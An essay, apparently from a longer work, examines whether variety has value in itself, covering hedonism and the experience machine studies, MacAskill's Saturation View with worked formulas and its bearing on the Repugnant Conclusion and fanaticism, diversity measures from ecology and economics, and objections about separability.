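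Bramble's reason for being a hedonist adds to this case. He argues that nothing can benefit or harm us unless it affects our experience. Van Gogh's enormous fame after his death, for example, did not make his unhappy life less unfortunate. If Bramble is right, an exact duplicate in another galaxy can't make your life worse for you, since you will never notice it.

Another objection is that preferring our own kind of richness is parochial. Humans like stories, novelty, music and company, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if the most valuable things in the universe were the ones that appeal to us. Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* gives two arguments that would support this objection.

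Sinhababu's first argument concerns which of our moral beliefs we should trust. We should rely on a way of forming beliefs to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true. Attending to our own experience reliably teaches us what it is like, for example that sounds have volume. Sinhababu thinks that when we attend to pleasure, we find in the same way that it is good. Our other moral beliefs come from less reliable sources. Many societies have believed that genocide was right, and evolution shaped our moral thinking to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, which getting morality right had no obvious benefit for. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. We would then have to give up the belief that variety matters in itself, and a taste for new foods and places could plausibly have helped our ancestors.

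The second argument aims at a standard of value that applies to every possible being:

1. Something is good if everyone capable of moral feelings *should* be pleased by it.
2. Moral feelings represent the world, as sensations do, so to say that we should have one is to say that it would be accurate.
3. Pictures and quotations are accurate when they are the same as what they represent. The only thing that is the same as pleasure, whoever feels it, is other pleasure.

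So everyone should be pleased by pleasure, whatever their species or culture, and pleasure is goodness.

The third step is the least convincing. Fear can be an accurate response to a bear without resembling one, and moral feelings may work more like fear than like pictures. The argument about reliability is harder to dismiss, but it supports hedonium less than it seems to. We might learn that a pleasure is good by attending to it, but we can't learn this way that two equal pleasures are twice as good as one, because that is a claim about how the values of separate experiences combine. Sinhababu holds that all equally strong pleasures are equally to be hoped for. This is compatible with Hurka's holistic reading, on which two identical lives are together worth less than the sum of their values, even though each keeps its full value. If we must give up the belief that variety matters because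 it didn't come from introspection, we should be just as suspicious of the belief that the values of pleasures add up, which a hedonist needs to get from the goodness of pleasure to a universe of hedonium.

The charge of parochialism can also be an objection to a future of rich human lives without being an objection to valuing variety. MacAskill points out that on the Saturation View, a future full of joyful, diverse people might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no alien or artificial kinds of mind. Anyone who values variety consistently has to welcome lives whose appeal no human would understand.

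### What people choose when Nozick offers the machine

Many philosophers have treated the experience machine as a decisive objection to hedonism, but experiments since 2010 that ask people what they would do have had much less one-sided results. Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, reversing Nozick's question. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested several versions on first-year students. In one, they advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and enjoyed that half far more. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with a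 pill that produces pleasure without replacing the real world. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote Boris's story so that he would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, asked American online workers about entering a machine themselves, and told one group that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

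| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's version, 79 students | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill | 53% |
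| Rowland | For Boris, equally happy either way, 81 people | 10% |
| Weijers (2019) | For oneself, 140 people | 42% |
| Weijers (2019) | For oneself, family and friends already in machines, 101 people | 68% |

De Brigard attributed his results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The prison result is weak evidence for this, because people have good reasons to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, since half of the students turned down a luxurious real life. But each group had only about two dozen students. Rowland also notes that if people do favour the status quo, this version biases them towards the machine instead of removing the bias.

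Comparing Weijers's versions gives an estimate of how much status quo bias contributes. The students' answers for Boris differed from their answers to Nozick's original question by about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions from the story accounts for 16 of these points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself accounts for another 12. The last 12 come from giving the stranger a past divided between reality and the machine, the change meant to neutralise the status quo. So the bias may be real, but most of the shift came from the other changes.

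Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable attachment. Basil Smith argued that people who refuse to switch want to keep particular people and places. Weijers's later results fit his argument well, since acceptance rose by 26 points once staying in reality no longer meant staying with family and friends. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the reluctance to plug in.

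When happiness was equal, 73 of Rowland's 81 participants chose reality, which seems to show that people value it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, and that they could have been hedging, since choosing reality meant giving up no happiness. Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, which largely answers the first objection but not the second. His result is compatible with Weijers's if people value both reality and pleasure and will give up some of one for enough of the other.

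None of these experiments tested a preference for variety. Weijers even described the machine's experiences as "vastly more enjoyable and varied" than real ones, so someone who cared about variety but not reality would have had reason to plug in. The results show that Nozick's example is not a quick refutation of hedonism, but they don't show that people would accept a uniform world.

### A whole world of pure pleasure

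*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) makes a similar complaint about the earlier studies. An experience machine offers a rich life, possibly including the pursuit of truth and beauty, so someone can choose it without being a hedonist. Inglis imagined a machine that produces only a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world, and then a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3 per cent of the people she asked at a Chinese university said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

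This is the closest anyone has come to asking people about hedonium, and they overwhelmingly rejected it. But the future Inglis described is simple as well as uniform, and nobody in it knows anything, does anything or has any relationships. People may have thought of drug addiction, or assumed that the high would become boring. Because the question was about everyone, they may also have had moral objections to imposing the machine. Even a pluralist who adds up value and has no objection to copies could have answered no.

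An experiment on what people think about repetition would have to keep everything else the same. Participants could compare two sets of planets that never make contact, with equally complex societies, real relationships and equal welfare on each planet. In one set every planet would have its own history, and in the other all the histories would be identical. Participants should be able to say that the two sets are equally good, and those who prefer variety should say how much welfare they would give up for it. Since we live in a varied world, status quo bias might favour variety, so some participants should get a reversed version in which astronomers have found exact copies of Earth throughout the universe, and the copies could begin to diverge with a small loss of welfare.

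## The Saturation View: a formula for the value of variety

Anyone willing to trade welfare for variety needs a way to say how much variety is worth. MacAskill's Saturation View gives a formula. He published a draft on 24 April 2026, based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. A couple of weeks later, in replies to comments on Forethought's draft, he wrote that they were preparing an academic paper. That paper doesn't seem to have appeared yet, so the April draft is still the fullest statement of the view. In an earlier version, MacAskill discounted each experience for its similarity to others, but he dropped this approach because he thought it had serious problems.

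On the Saturation View, any one kind of experience can add only a limited amount of value to the world, however often it occurs. Forethought compares the possible types of experience to a colour wheel with a tiny lamp over each point. Each good experience sends current to the lamp over its own type and to the lamps nearby. Each extra unit of current brightens a lamp by less than the one before, and no lamp can reach its maximum brightness. If nothing bad happens, the value of a world is the total light on the wheel. MacAskill calls the current at a point its *intensity* and the brightness there its *illumination*.

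### Ten separate types

The simplest case leaves out the nearby lamps. Suppose there are ten types of experience with nothing in common, and that a type containing x units of welfare adds this much to the value of the world:

φ(x) = x / (1 + x)

φ (phi) stands for the *saturation function*, which starts at 0 and rises towards 1 without ever reaching it. The first unit of welfare in a type adds 0.5, the second adds 0.17 and the tenth adds 0.009.

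| How the welfare is spread | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 units in one type | 90 | 0.989 |
| 180 units in one type | 180 | 0.994 |
| 9 units in each of ten types | 90 | 9.000 |
| 1 unit in each of ten types | 10 | 5.000 |

If a planner who makes only one type doubles its efficiency, the world becomes twice as good on the total view, but only about half a per cent better on the Saturation View. Spreading the original 90 units evenly across ten types instead makes it about nine times as good. On this view, the planner should choose ten types over one even if that meant giving up eight ninths of all welfare.

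This curve flattens much sooner than MacAskill intends. It makes a second unit of the same bliss worth only a third as much as the first, whereas he thinks an exact copy of an experience adds almost as much value as the original. One way to get this result is to use x / (K + x), where K is some very large number. Copies then add nearly equal amounts until their total welfare becomes a noticeable fraction of K. Another is to choose a curve that stays straight for longer, such as

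φ(x) = x / (1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k = 10, this stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to the limit. MacAskill calls this feature *soft saturation*.

A planner's best choice depends heavily on the size of K. In the earlier example, A lives yield 10 units of welfare per unit of resource and B lives yield 9. If K is a trillion, the planner should make only A lives until they contain about 54 billion units of welfare, before making any B lives. If K is a trillion trillion, that threshold is a trillion times higher. On this view, a large enough monoculture is a mistake, but the draft doesn't give a value for K, so we can't calculate how large is too large.

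### Types that resemble each other

Treating types as entirely separate makes the result depend on how we count them. Suppose all 90 units of welfare come from climbing, shared equally among ten mountains. The world scores 0.99 if climbing is one type, but 9.0 if each mountain is a separate type. The Saturation View avoids this by assigning distances between types. Climbs on ten similar mountains are close together, so they mostly cover the same small region, and dividing climbing more finely hardly changes the total.

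The draft illustrates this with a grid of nine cells. The eight outer cells represent types of experience whose welfare is at least 0.01 or at most −0.01. The grey cell in the centre is for experiences closer to zero. An experience of an outer type divides its welfare equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type spreads its welfare over four cells and a type in the middle of an edge over six. A grey experience contributes only to its own cell.

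The draft's example has two red experiences, with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6, and a turquoise one with welfare −4. We can place red in the top left corner, purple next to it in the middle of the top edge, and turquoise in the bottom right corner.

1. Red has 8 units, so it sends 2 to each of four cells.
2. Purple sends 1 to each of six cells, which include all four of red's. Four cells now have a positive intensity of 3 and two have 1. Since φ(3) = 0.75 and φ(1) = 0.5, the positive value is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.
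3. Turquoise sends 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells, for a negative value of 4 × 0.5 = 2.
4. The value of the world is 4 − 2 = 2.

This is what each cell contributes:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Centre | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The Saturation View applies the saturation function φ to good and bad separately. The middle right cell has 1 unit of each, and they cancel. The centre cell has 3 good units and 1 bad one, which leaves 0.25, whereas applying φ to the difference of 2 would give 0.67.

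If everyone has the same good experience, the value of the world stays below 4 for a corner type and below 6 for an edge type, however many copies there are. A world that uses the whole grid can approach 9. The draft gives these limits as at most 6 for Homogeneity and 9 for Variety. But approaching 9 takes little variety. A world with only two types, in the middle of opposite edges, could also do so because together they cover all nine cells.

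MacAskill intends each experience to light a far smaller part of the landscape, a feature he calls *tiny reach*. He thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. If no experience can realize more than a trillionth of the available value, for example, a world needs at least a trillion sufficiently different experiences to realize all of it.

### The full formula

The full version replaces the cells with a continuous landscape, so it replaces the sum over cells with an integral:

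V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

The positive intensity at a location s is

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) × κ( d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ) )

where the sum includes every value-bearer with positive welfare. The negative intensity I⁻(s) uses the same formula for those with negative welfare, ignoring the minus sign.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A location in the landscape, which is one possible type |
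| tᵢ and uᵢ | The type and the welfare of value-bearer number i |
| f | Converts welfare into intensity; normally f(u) = u, but a flattening curve would give priority to the worse off |
| d(tᵢ, s) | The distance between the value-bearer's type and s |
| R(uᵢ) | The value-bearer's reach, which may increase with its welfare |
| κ (kappa) | How intensity falls off, from 1 at the value-bearer's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach |
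| φ | The saturation function, which rises from 0 towards 1 |
| C(s) | The cap, or how much value is available around s when it is fully lit |
| μ (mu) | The size of each part of the landscape, so that larger parts count for more |

Suppose an experience has welfare 10 and a reach of 4, and κ falls linearly with distance. The experience adds an intensity of 10 at its own type, 7.5 at distance 1, 5 at distance 2 and nothing at distance 4 or beyond. To value the world, we add up the intensities at each location, apply φ, multiply by the cap and total the results across the landscape.

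A type does not include the level of welfare, so making an experience better without changing its character adds intensity but not variety. MacAskill prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives or satisfied preferences.

He calls any axiology with this structure a *lumination* view. The Saturation View adds two conditions. Copies of a single type must always fall short of the available value by at least a fixed amount, and barely good experiences must not be able to achieve as much value as better ones can.

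The grid divides an experience's welfare among the locations it lights, but the full formula doesn't, so a wider reach adds effects elsewhere without reducing the effect at the experience's own type. If doubling an experience's welfare also doubled the area it lit, the experience could add four times as much value, even in an otherwise empty world. MacAskill wants the view to agree with the total view in small populations, and soft saturation is therefore not enough to ensure this. We would also have to divide intensity as the grid does, which the draft mentions only as an option, and give every neighbourhood the same cap.

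### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

MacAskill proposes the view to avoid the *Repugnant Conclusion* as well as to account for the value of variety. The Repugnant Conclusion is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that for any world of excellent lives, there is a better world in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The total view implies this because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed sum.

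Two principles that sound harmless can lead to the same place without adding anything up. One is that a world gets no worse if everyone in it becomes better off and some extra people with good lives join them. The other is that, for a given population, a world with higher average welfare and less inequality is better. Parfit's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a million people at welfare 100.
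2. Raise them to 101 and add a trillion people at 0.001. By the principle about extra people, this world is at least as good.
3. Now put all these people at 0.002. Average welfare rises from about 0.0011 to 0.002 and inequality disappears, so this world is better still.

Everyone now has a life barely worth living, yet this world is better than the one we started with. We can reach the same result from any starting world by adding enough extra people.

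Forethought accepts both principles only where the types stay the same. In the grid, any experience with welfare below 0.01 is grey, so the people who had excellent experiences in step 2 can't keep their types in step 3, and the principle about equality doesn't apply. The formula also gives the opposite ranking. If the million excellent experiences cover the outer cells, the first world scores nearly 9, while grey experiences light only their own cell and together always score less than 1. One edge-type experience at welfare 2 scores 1.5, so it is better than any number of grey ones.

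But the grid has a problem just above the line. Its outer types can have welfare as low as 0.01, and a world with enough experiences at that level, spread across all eight types, would score close to 9. Any world of excellent experiences scores less than 9, so some world of experiences at 0.01 is better than it. If an excellent experience has welfare 10, an experience at 0.01 is a thousandth as good, which still seems barely good. The full formula can do better by letting the range of available types and their reach grow gradually with welfare, so that each level has its own ceiling.

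Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on the upper limit. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but grows without limit. With φ(x) = ln(1 + x), the world with 9 units in each of ten types scores about 23. A single type reaches that score with ten billion units, which ten trillion experiences worth 0.001 each would supply. A logarithm still favours variety at any fixed level of total welfare, but it doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. So someone could accept that near-copies add less and less value without accepting that their total value has a limit.

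MacAskill gives a reason for the limit that doesn't depend on the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks no number of replicas of one life, even an excellent one, would be better than a world full of excellent and very different lives. Someone who agrees has a reason to put a ceiling on the value of each type. The reader who suggested the logarithm has a different intuition, that the universe gains from a new happy person however many similar minds it already contains.

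The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several other theorems in which plausible principles lead to conclusions like Parfit's. The Saturation View avoids those conclusions by rejecting the principle that a large enough benefit can always outweigh a certain small loss to someone badly off. In the case of ten separate types, suppose one type has 999 units of welfare and another has 1. Further benefits within the larger type can never add more than 0.001 to the world's value, but taking 0.01 units from the smaller type lowers it by about 0.0025, so no benefit to the larger type could outweigh that loss. MacAskill keeps the principle only for benefits in regions that are still far enough from saturation.

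### Whether barely good experiences could be varied

The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the best possible arrangement of barely good experiences has less value than better experiences can achieve. MacAskill calls this condition *low-welfare confinement*. It could hold because barely good experiences occupy a small part of the landscape, because each lights very little of it, or because the regions they can light have low caps.

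Several readers thought the view relied too heavily on this assumption. A commenter on Forethought's replies at LessWrong pointed out that if every type can occur at low welfare, the Repugnant Conclusion returns. In the ten-type case, nine thousand experiences at welfare 0.001 in each type score 9.0, the same as one experience at welfare 9 in each, and any larger number scores more. Another commenter found it contrived to put barely good experiences in a small region, but was less bothered by the proposal that they are thinly scattered and each lights only a small area.

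The first of MacAskill's two defences is that distances and caps represent which variety is worth having, rather than anything independent of value, and that we should choose them so that the theory fits our considered judgements. One of those judgements is that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Another is that a future containing only barely good experiences would be far from the best possible, however many kinds it contained, because it would lack everything truly wonderful.

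This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but if we chose the caps partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, then avoiding it is not further evidence for the theory. The judgement about wonderful experiences is better support because it isn't about population size. But someone could accept that judgement without thinking that variety matters at all, since it is about how good experiences are.

The second defence appeals to similarity in the ordinary sense. MacAskill argues that barely positive welfare is a tiny part of the range of welfare, so there should be less variety within it. He also thinks some experiences, such as creative insight, orgasm and awe at the sublime, can't be barely enjoyable, though riding a bicycle can be.

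The argument from the range of welfare is weak because, on this view, welfare is not part of an experience's type, so a narrow band of welfare could contain a narrow range of types or nearly all of them. The examples help more, though they aren't decisive. A slightly better way to load the dishwasher may be a creative insight that is barely worth having. Parfit's original example of Muzak and potatoes is certainly monotonous, but we could instead imagine a world of weak tea, half-remembered tunes, mild jokes, warm pavements and countless faint pleasures of alien senses. To keep that world confined, MacAskill probably has to fall back on the first defence and say that its variety isn't worth much.

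A barely good *life*, by contrast, can contain a wide range of experiences. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave the example of lives that have many ups and downs but are barely positive overall. MacAskill could say that even these lives lack the kind of diversity that matters, but he leans towards counting experiences, which means accepting a version of the Repugnant Conclusion about such "rollercoaster" lives.

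Suppose a thousand people each have 100 units of joy and 99.99 units of pain. The joy is divided evenly among ten types, but the pain is all of one type. The joy scores almost 10 and the pain almost 1, so the world scores about 9, the same as a world with a total of 90 units of joy spread evenly across the ten types and no pain. On the total view, the thousand people have only 10 units of welfare between them. MacAskill doesn't find the rollercoaster version repugnant, and he is commissioning research on whether other people do.

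A commenter on Forethought's EA Forum post argued that such lives bring back an even worse conclusion, on which the better world also contains many people whose lives are terrible. If computations can be conscious, there may be no limit to how many different experiences a computer could produce. Each new mixed life could then contain unique joys and pains, so its value would never diminish. The formula doesn't quite allow this, because it puts a finite limit on the value of the whole landscape, so an endless supply of new types can't all add the same amount. But as the thousand people show, mixed lives can score highly without exceeding the limit. How bad this is depends on how the view treats suffering, which is a larger problem for it.

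### Tiny chances of enormous value

A ceiling on value also limits how much a gamble can be worth. Anyone who maximises expected value on the total view has to accept *fanaticism*, the claim that for any guaranteed outcome, however good, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable, even if the gamble otherwise yields nothing. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion units of welfare is better than a certain 90 units.

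With ten separate types, the 90 units score 9.0 if we spread them evenly, and nothing can score more than 10. A one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome is therefore worth at most a hundred-millionth. More generally, a guaranteed outcome B is better than a chance p of anything whatsoever, with nothing otherwise, if

p < V(B) / V_max

where V_max is the upper limit on value. The theory doesn't need a special rule for ignoring small probabilities. It multiplies probabilities by values in the usual way.

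There is a well-known argument that fanaticism is hard to avoid. If you are guaranteed a good outcome, trading it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare seems clearly worth the risk, and so does another trade on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, you would have about a two-in-ten-billion-trillion chance of an almost inconceivably good outcome, and otherwise get nothing.

Forethought argues that the Saturation View provides a principled point at which to stop accepting trades. In the ten-type case, the first trade raises the expected value from 9.00 to 9.88, and the second raises it to 9.97. The third lowers it very slightly. By then, every type has so much welfare that multiplying it by ten adds almost no value, and the gain is too small to justify an additional risk of one in a thousand.

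The protection this offers in practice depends on how far we are from the ceiling. Suppose the landscape has room for a trillion trillion times as much value as some guaranteed outcome. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling half the landscape would then be worth 500 trillion times as much as the guarantee. Tiny reach and soft saturation both raise the ceiling, because they require vast numbers of different experiences, and vast numbers of copies, before returns diminish. These features make the view agree with the total view about small populations, but they also make it accept many gambles that look fanatical. It rejects fanaticism only in the strict sense that, below some probability, no prize is large enough to outweigh the guarantee.

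### Where the distances come from

None of these calculations measures how far apart two real experiences are. *Replication Ethics* (2017) raised the same difficulty more than eight years before MacAskill's draft. It addressed the concern that researchers might set an AI to produce as many emulated human lives as possible. To prevent a future of near-copies, it suggested telling the AI that a group of sufficiently similar lives is worth at most a little more than the same number of identical ones. The AI would then need a measure it could calculate of the distance between any two lives, and it is unclear whether anyone could provide one.

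MacAskill leaves open whether the distances match some independent notion of similarity. For now he treats them as mathematical devices that produce a plausible ranking of worlds. Cosmos Institute objects to picturing experience as a map with a fixed structure, on which joy, awe and the satisfaction of solving a problem each have their own region. It argues that people can find out what is worth doing only by living, in which case nobody could draw such a map in advance.

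We can draw some conclusions while knowing very little about the map. As long as no single type can light more than a small part of the landscape, a large enough population of copies will be worse than a varied one with the same total welfare, wherever the other types are. That is enough to reject a universe of hedonium, but choosing between a billion copies of an improved Earth and a billion Earths with different histories also requires knowing how far apart human civilisations are. If they are all close together, different histories add little value, whereas if they are far apart, copying one Earth gives up most of the value that different histories could add.

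Even if distances are value judgements, they have to be consistent with each other. If composing a symphony is 1 unit away from writing an opera, and writing an opera is 1 unit away from writing a novel, then the symphony and the novel can be at most 2 units apart. Someone who thinks they are further apart than that has to increase at least one of the smaller distances. We can therefore use the formula to find conflicts among our judgements about variety, but not to make those judgements.

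### What ecologists and economists measure

Ecologists face a similar problem when they say that one forest is more diverse than another. Counting species isn't enough, since ten very different plants make a more diverse meadow than ten kinds of grass. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, study a family of measures, which Leinster had introduced with Christina Cobbold, that takes similarity into account. One member of the family is

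D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where pᵢ is the proportion of individuals belonging to species i, Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between species i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum includes every pair, counting each species paired with itself. The sum is the expected similarity of two individuals picked at random, so D is higher when they are likely to be different. Ten equally common species with nothing in common have a diversity of 10.

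Other measures in the family give more or less weight to rare species. Leinster and Meckes prove that, for a fixed list of species, the same mixture maximises diversity on all of these measures. In one of their examples, a pond has two similar species of frog and one of newt. The most diverse mixture is 47.8 per cent newts and 26.1 per cent each species of frog. Equal thirds would be less diverse because two-thirds of the animals would be similar frogs. A planner who knew how similar different lives were could use the same method to find the most diverse mixture of lives.

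This measure wouldn't be a complete axiology, because it depends only on proportions. If half a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. A world of ten happy people could be as diverse as one of ten billion, and a world of varied torture as diverse as one of varied joy. Adding something similar to what is already there can even reduce diversity. Suppose a forest has one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common, where any two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and the oak has no similarity to any of them. Adding an eleventh, equally common pine species lowers D from 1.32 to 1.30. On the Saturation View, by contrast, adding a good experience never makes the world worse, even if it is nearly identical to many others.

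Anyone using the measure must also decide how similar the species are. Ecologists can base similarity on genes, family trees or what species do in an ecosystem. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out that these choices may give opposite answers about which community is more diverse. Even treating all species as completely different is a choice rather than a neutral default.

An approach from economics comes closer to MacAskill's formula. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) measure a group's diversity by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one member has. Suppose the attributes "mammal", "fish", "whale", "rhinoceros" and "shark" are each worth 1. A whale and a shark together are worth 4, but a whale and a rhinoceros are worth only 3, because "mammal" counts once. As with experiences on the Saturation View, the more a group already contains, the less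 a new member tends to add.

*Diversity*, a later survey by Nehring and Puppe, also describes an index that takes account of how common each attribute is. For each attribute, the index applies a curve with diminishing returns to the share of individuals that have it and multiplies the result by the attribute's weight. It then adds up the products. This becomes a simple version of the Saturation View if we replace the share of individuals with their total welfare and use one attribute for each location in the landscape, namely being close enough to light it. The weights then serve as the caps.

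This similarity also shows that distances alone don't settle how varied a group is. To adapt an example from Nehring and Puppe, suppose we sort lives into sixteen types by whether they are devout, musical, sociable and athletic. Groups A and B each contain four lives, and three are the same in both: one with none of these traits, one sociable and athletic, and one devout and sociable. The fourth life is musical and sociable in group A, and devout and athletic in group B. In both groups, any two lives differ in exactly two traits. But if Nehring and Puppe's approach gives equal weights to equally specific combinations of traits, group A is more diverse, because nobody in group B is musical.

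One version of the Saturation View reverses this ranking. In it, each life lights its own type and every type that differs from it in one trait. With enough copies of each life, group A lights 11 of the sixteen types and group B lights 12, because all four lives in group A are close to the type that is only sociable. The two methods use the same distances but rank the groups' variety differently. To choose between them, we have to decide whether it matters more that some lives are musical or that the lives overlap less.

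## Objections to valuing variety in itself

A measure of variety belongs in a theory of value only if variety has value in itself, and many of MacAskill's readers denied that it does. Some of their objections apply to any theory that treats variety as valuable in itself. Others arise because the Saturation View limits how good or bad a world can be.

### Better for no one

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Elliott Thornley asks what you could say to someone like the painter, who could have led the diver's better life. You could tell her that the universe is now more varied, but no one, including her, benefits from that. Thornley adds that you wouldn't care about the extra variety if you had to live there. He cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

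This objection is close to a more general principle that Parfit calls the *Narrow Telic Principle*, on which an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. Few people who add up welfare can accept this. A couple might be able to have a child with welfare 20 now, or wait and have a different child with welfare 80. Having the first child is worse for no one, but it is the worse outcome on the total view. Thornley doesn't need such a strong principle. The same people exist either way in the painter's case, so ordinary Pareto is enough, and the total view satisfies it.

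In a follow-up to Forethought's draft, MacAskill replies that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond their effect on welfare. Anyone who thinks that destroying a forest nobody visits could make the world worse, even if it made everyone very slightly better off, already rejects Pareto. The reply works against them, but not against hedonists or others who think only welfare matters. MacAskill wants the view to appeal to those people too, since he says it keeps to the spirit of welfarism. The comparison is also imperfect, because a forest is a particular thing that someone could value, while the variety of three lives is only a relation among them.

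His other reply is that we sometimes accept moments that are less than the best for the sake of a richer life. But the painter gets no richer life in return. A comment at LessWrong on Forethought's replies adds that we judge our own lives as wholes much more than we judge worlds that way. We don't just try to fit as much good as possible into a life, but someone ranking worlds from a purely altruistic point of view might reasonably want as much good as possible in them.

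Another critic argues that anyone who finds the varied world better is imagining an observer who doesn't exist. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal, and each person is exactly as well off as in the first world. Neither person has any reason to prefer either world, so the critic concludes that the first can seem better only to someone observing both rooms. The critic calls this imagined observer a *reified referent*, a nonexistent being whose preferences we have included in our moral reasoning, and proposes testing every claim about value by restating it in terms of what someone feels or will feel.

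The test is also a problem for the total view, which seems to need an imaginary observer too, since nobody feels the sum of everyone's welfare. The critic answers that this observer only counts what real beings feel, whereas an observer who prefers variety adds a preference of its own. But adding up welfare, rather than averaging it or giving priority to the worst off, is also a choice about how to combine what people feel. The case of the sealed rooms does differ in that switching worlds changes nobody's welfare. The dispute is therefore about whether one outcome can be better than another when the same people exist in both and are equally well off. Anyone who prefers two galaxies with different histories to two with the same history already accepts that it can, and neither side has much of an argument that doesn't assume its own answer.

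### Aliens and ancient Egyptians

A painter adds more variety to a universe full of divers than to one full of painters. So anyone who values variety in itself has to reject separability, the principle that the value a life adds doesn't depend on what else exists, and has to know what already exists before deciding what to create.

If variety is valuable in itself, the value of creating a new life can depend on lives that are long over, which can seem absurd. Jeff McMahan raised this objection against the average view in 1981, and Parfit later gave it its usual form: research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, the simplest way to avoid all such objections is to accept full separability, but this leaves few views to choose from. Forethought cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson showing that, given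 some standard technical assumptions, only critical-level views are separable, with the total view as a special case.

Theories can violate separability to very different degrees. On the *variable value* view, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983 and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed in 1989, extra people add less and less value as the population grows. Tarsney and Thomas write the simpler version as

V = A × g(n)

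where A is average welfare, n is the number of people who ever live, and g is a function that rises towards a limit. Let g(n) = 100n / (100 + n), and suppose that 900 people have lived so far. A couple could now have a child at welfare 50.

| Average welfare of the first 900 | Value without the child | Value with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 904 |
| 90 | 8,100 | 8,097 |

The same happy child makes one world better and the other worse, even if the first 900 people died thousands of years ago.

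On the Saturation View, a good experience never makes the world worse, and earlier lives affect how much value a new life adds only if they were similar to it. If two populations light parts of the landscape that don't overlap, their values add up. MacAskill expects this to be normal for small populations because each experience reaches so little of the landscape. If one experience lights at most a trillionth of it, a million light at most a millionth.

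This doesn't help much with the Egyptians, who fell in love, drank beer and grieved with human brains like ours. Their experiences are probably among the closest to ours in the landscape, so MacAskill has to rely on soft saturation for them. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at around 100 billion. Suppose each of them had a million units of welfare of exactly the same type as a new child's, and that the curve is x / (K + x), with K at a trillion trillion. The child's welfare would then add about one part in five million less value than if none of them had lived.

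Aliens could make a much bigger difference. Tarsney and Thomas mention that a spacefaring civilisation might support 10³⁰ individuals or more. If such a civilisation had already produced 10³⁰ units of the same type of welfare, the child's welfare would add only about a trillionth as much as it otherwise would. The child would be just as happy, and we might never be able to find out that the civilisation existed.

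MacAskill thinks the objection loses its force in cases like this. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, he would find it natural to create something new instead of another. He compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate enough in normal conditions and fails only in extreme ones. A commenter on Forethought's EA Forum post replies that the Repugnant Conclusion is also an extreme case, since it involves enormous populations. This seems right, because MacAskill can't consistently use our reactions to enormous populations as evidence against the total view while dismissing them as objections to his own.

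He also has a more speculative reply. Parfit held that what matters in survival is a psychological connection with a future person through the right kind of cause. If the cause doesn't matter, the existence of someone in a distant galaxy whose mind happened to continue yours would count as your survival. The lives that make repeating yours less valuable might then all be parts of one life in some sense, and the claim that variety matters within a life is less controversial. But psychological continuity can run through a chain of small steps, so in a large enough universe a series of slightly different people would connect the painter to the diver, and almost everyone might be part of the same life.

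### Varied hells and cheap suffering

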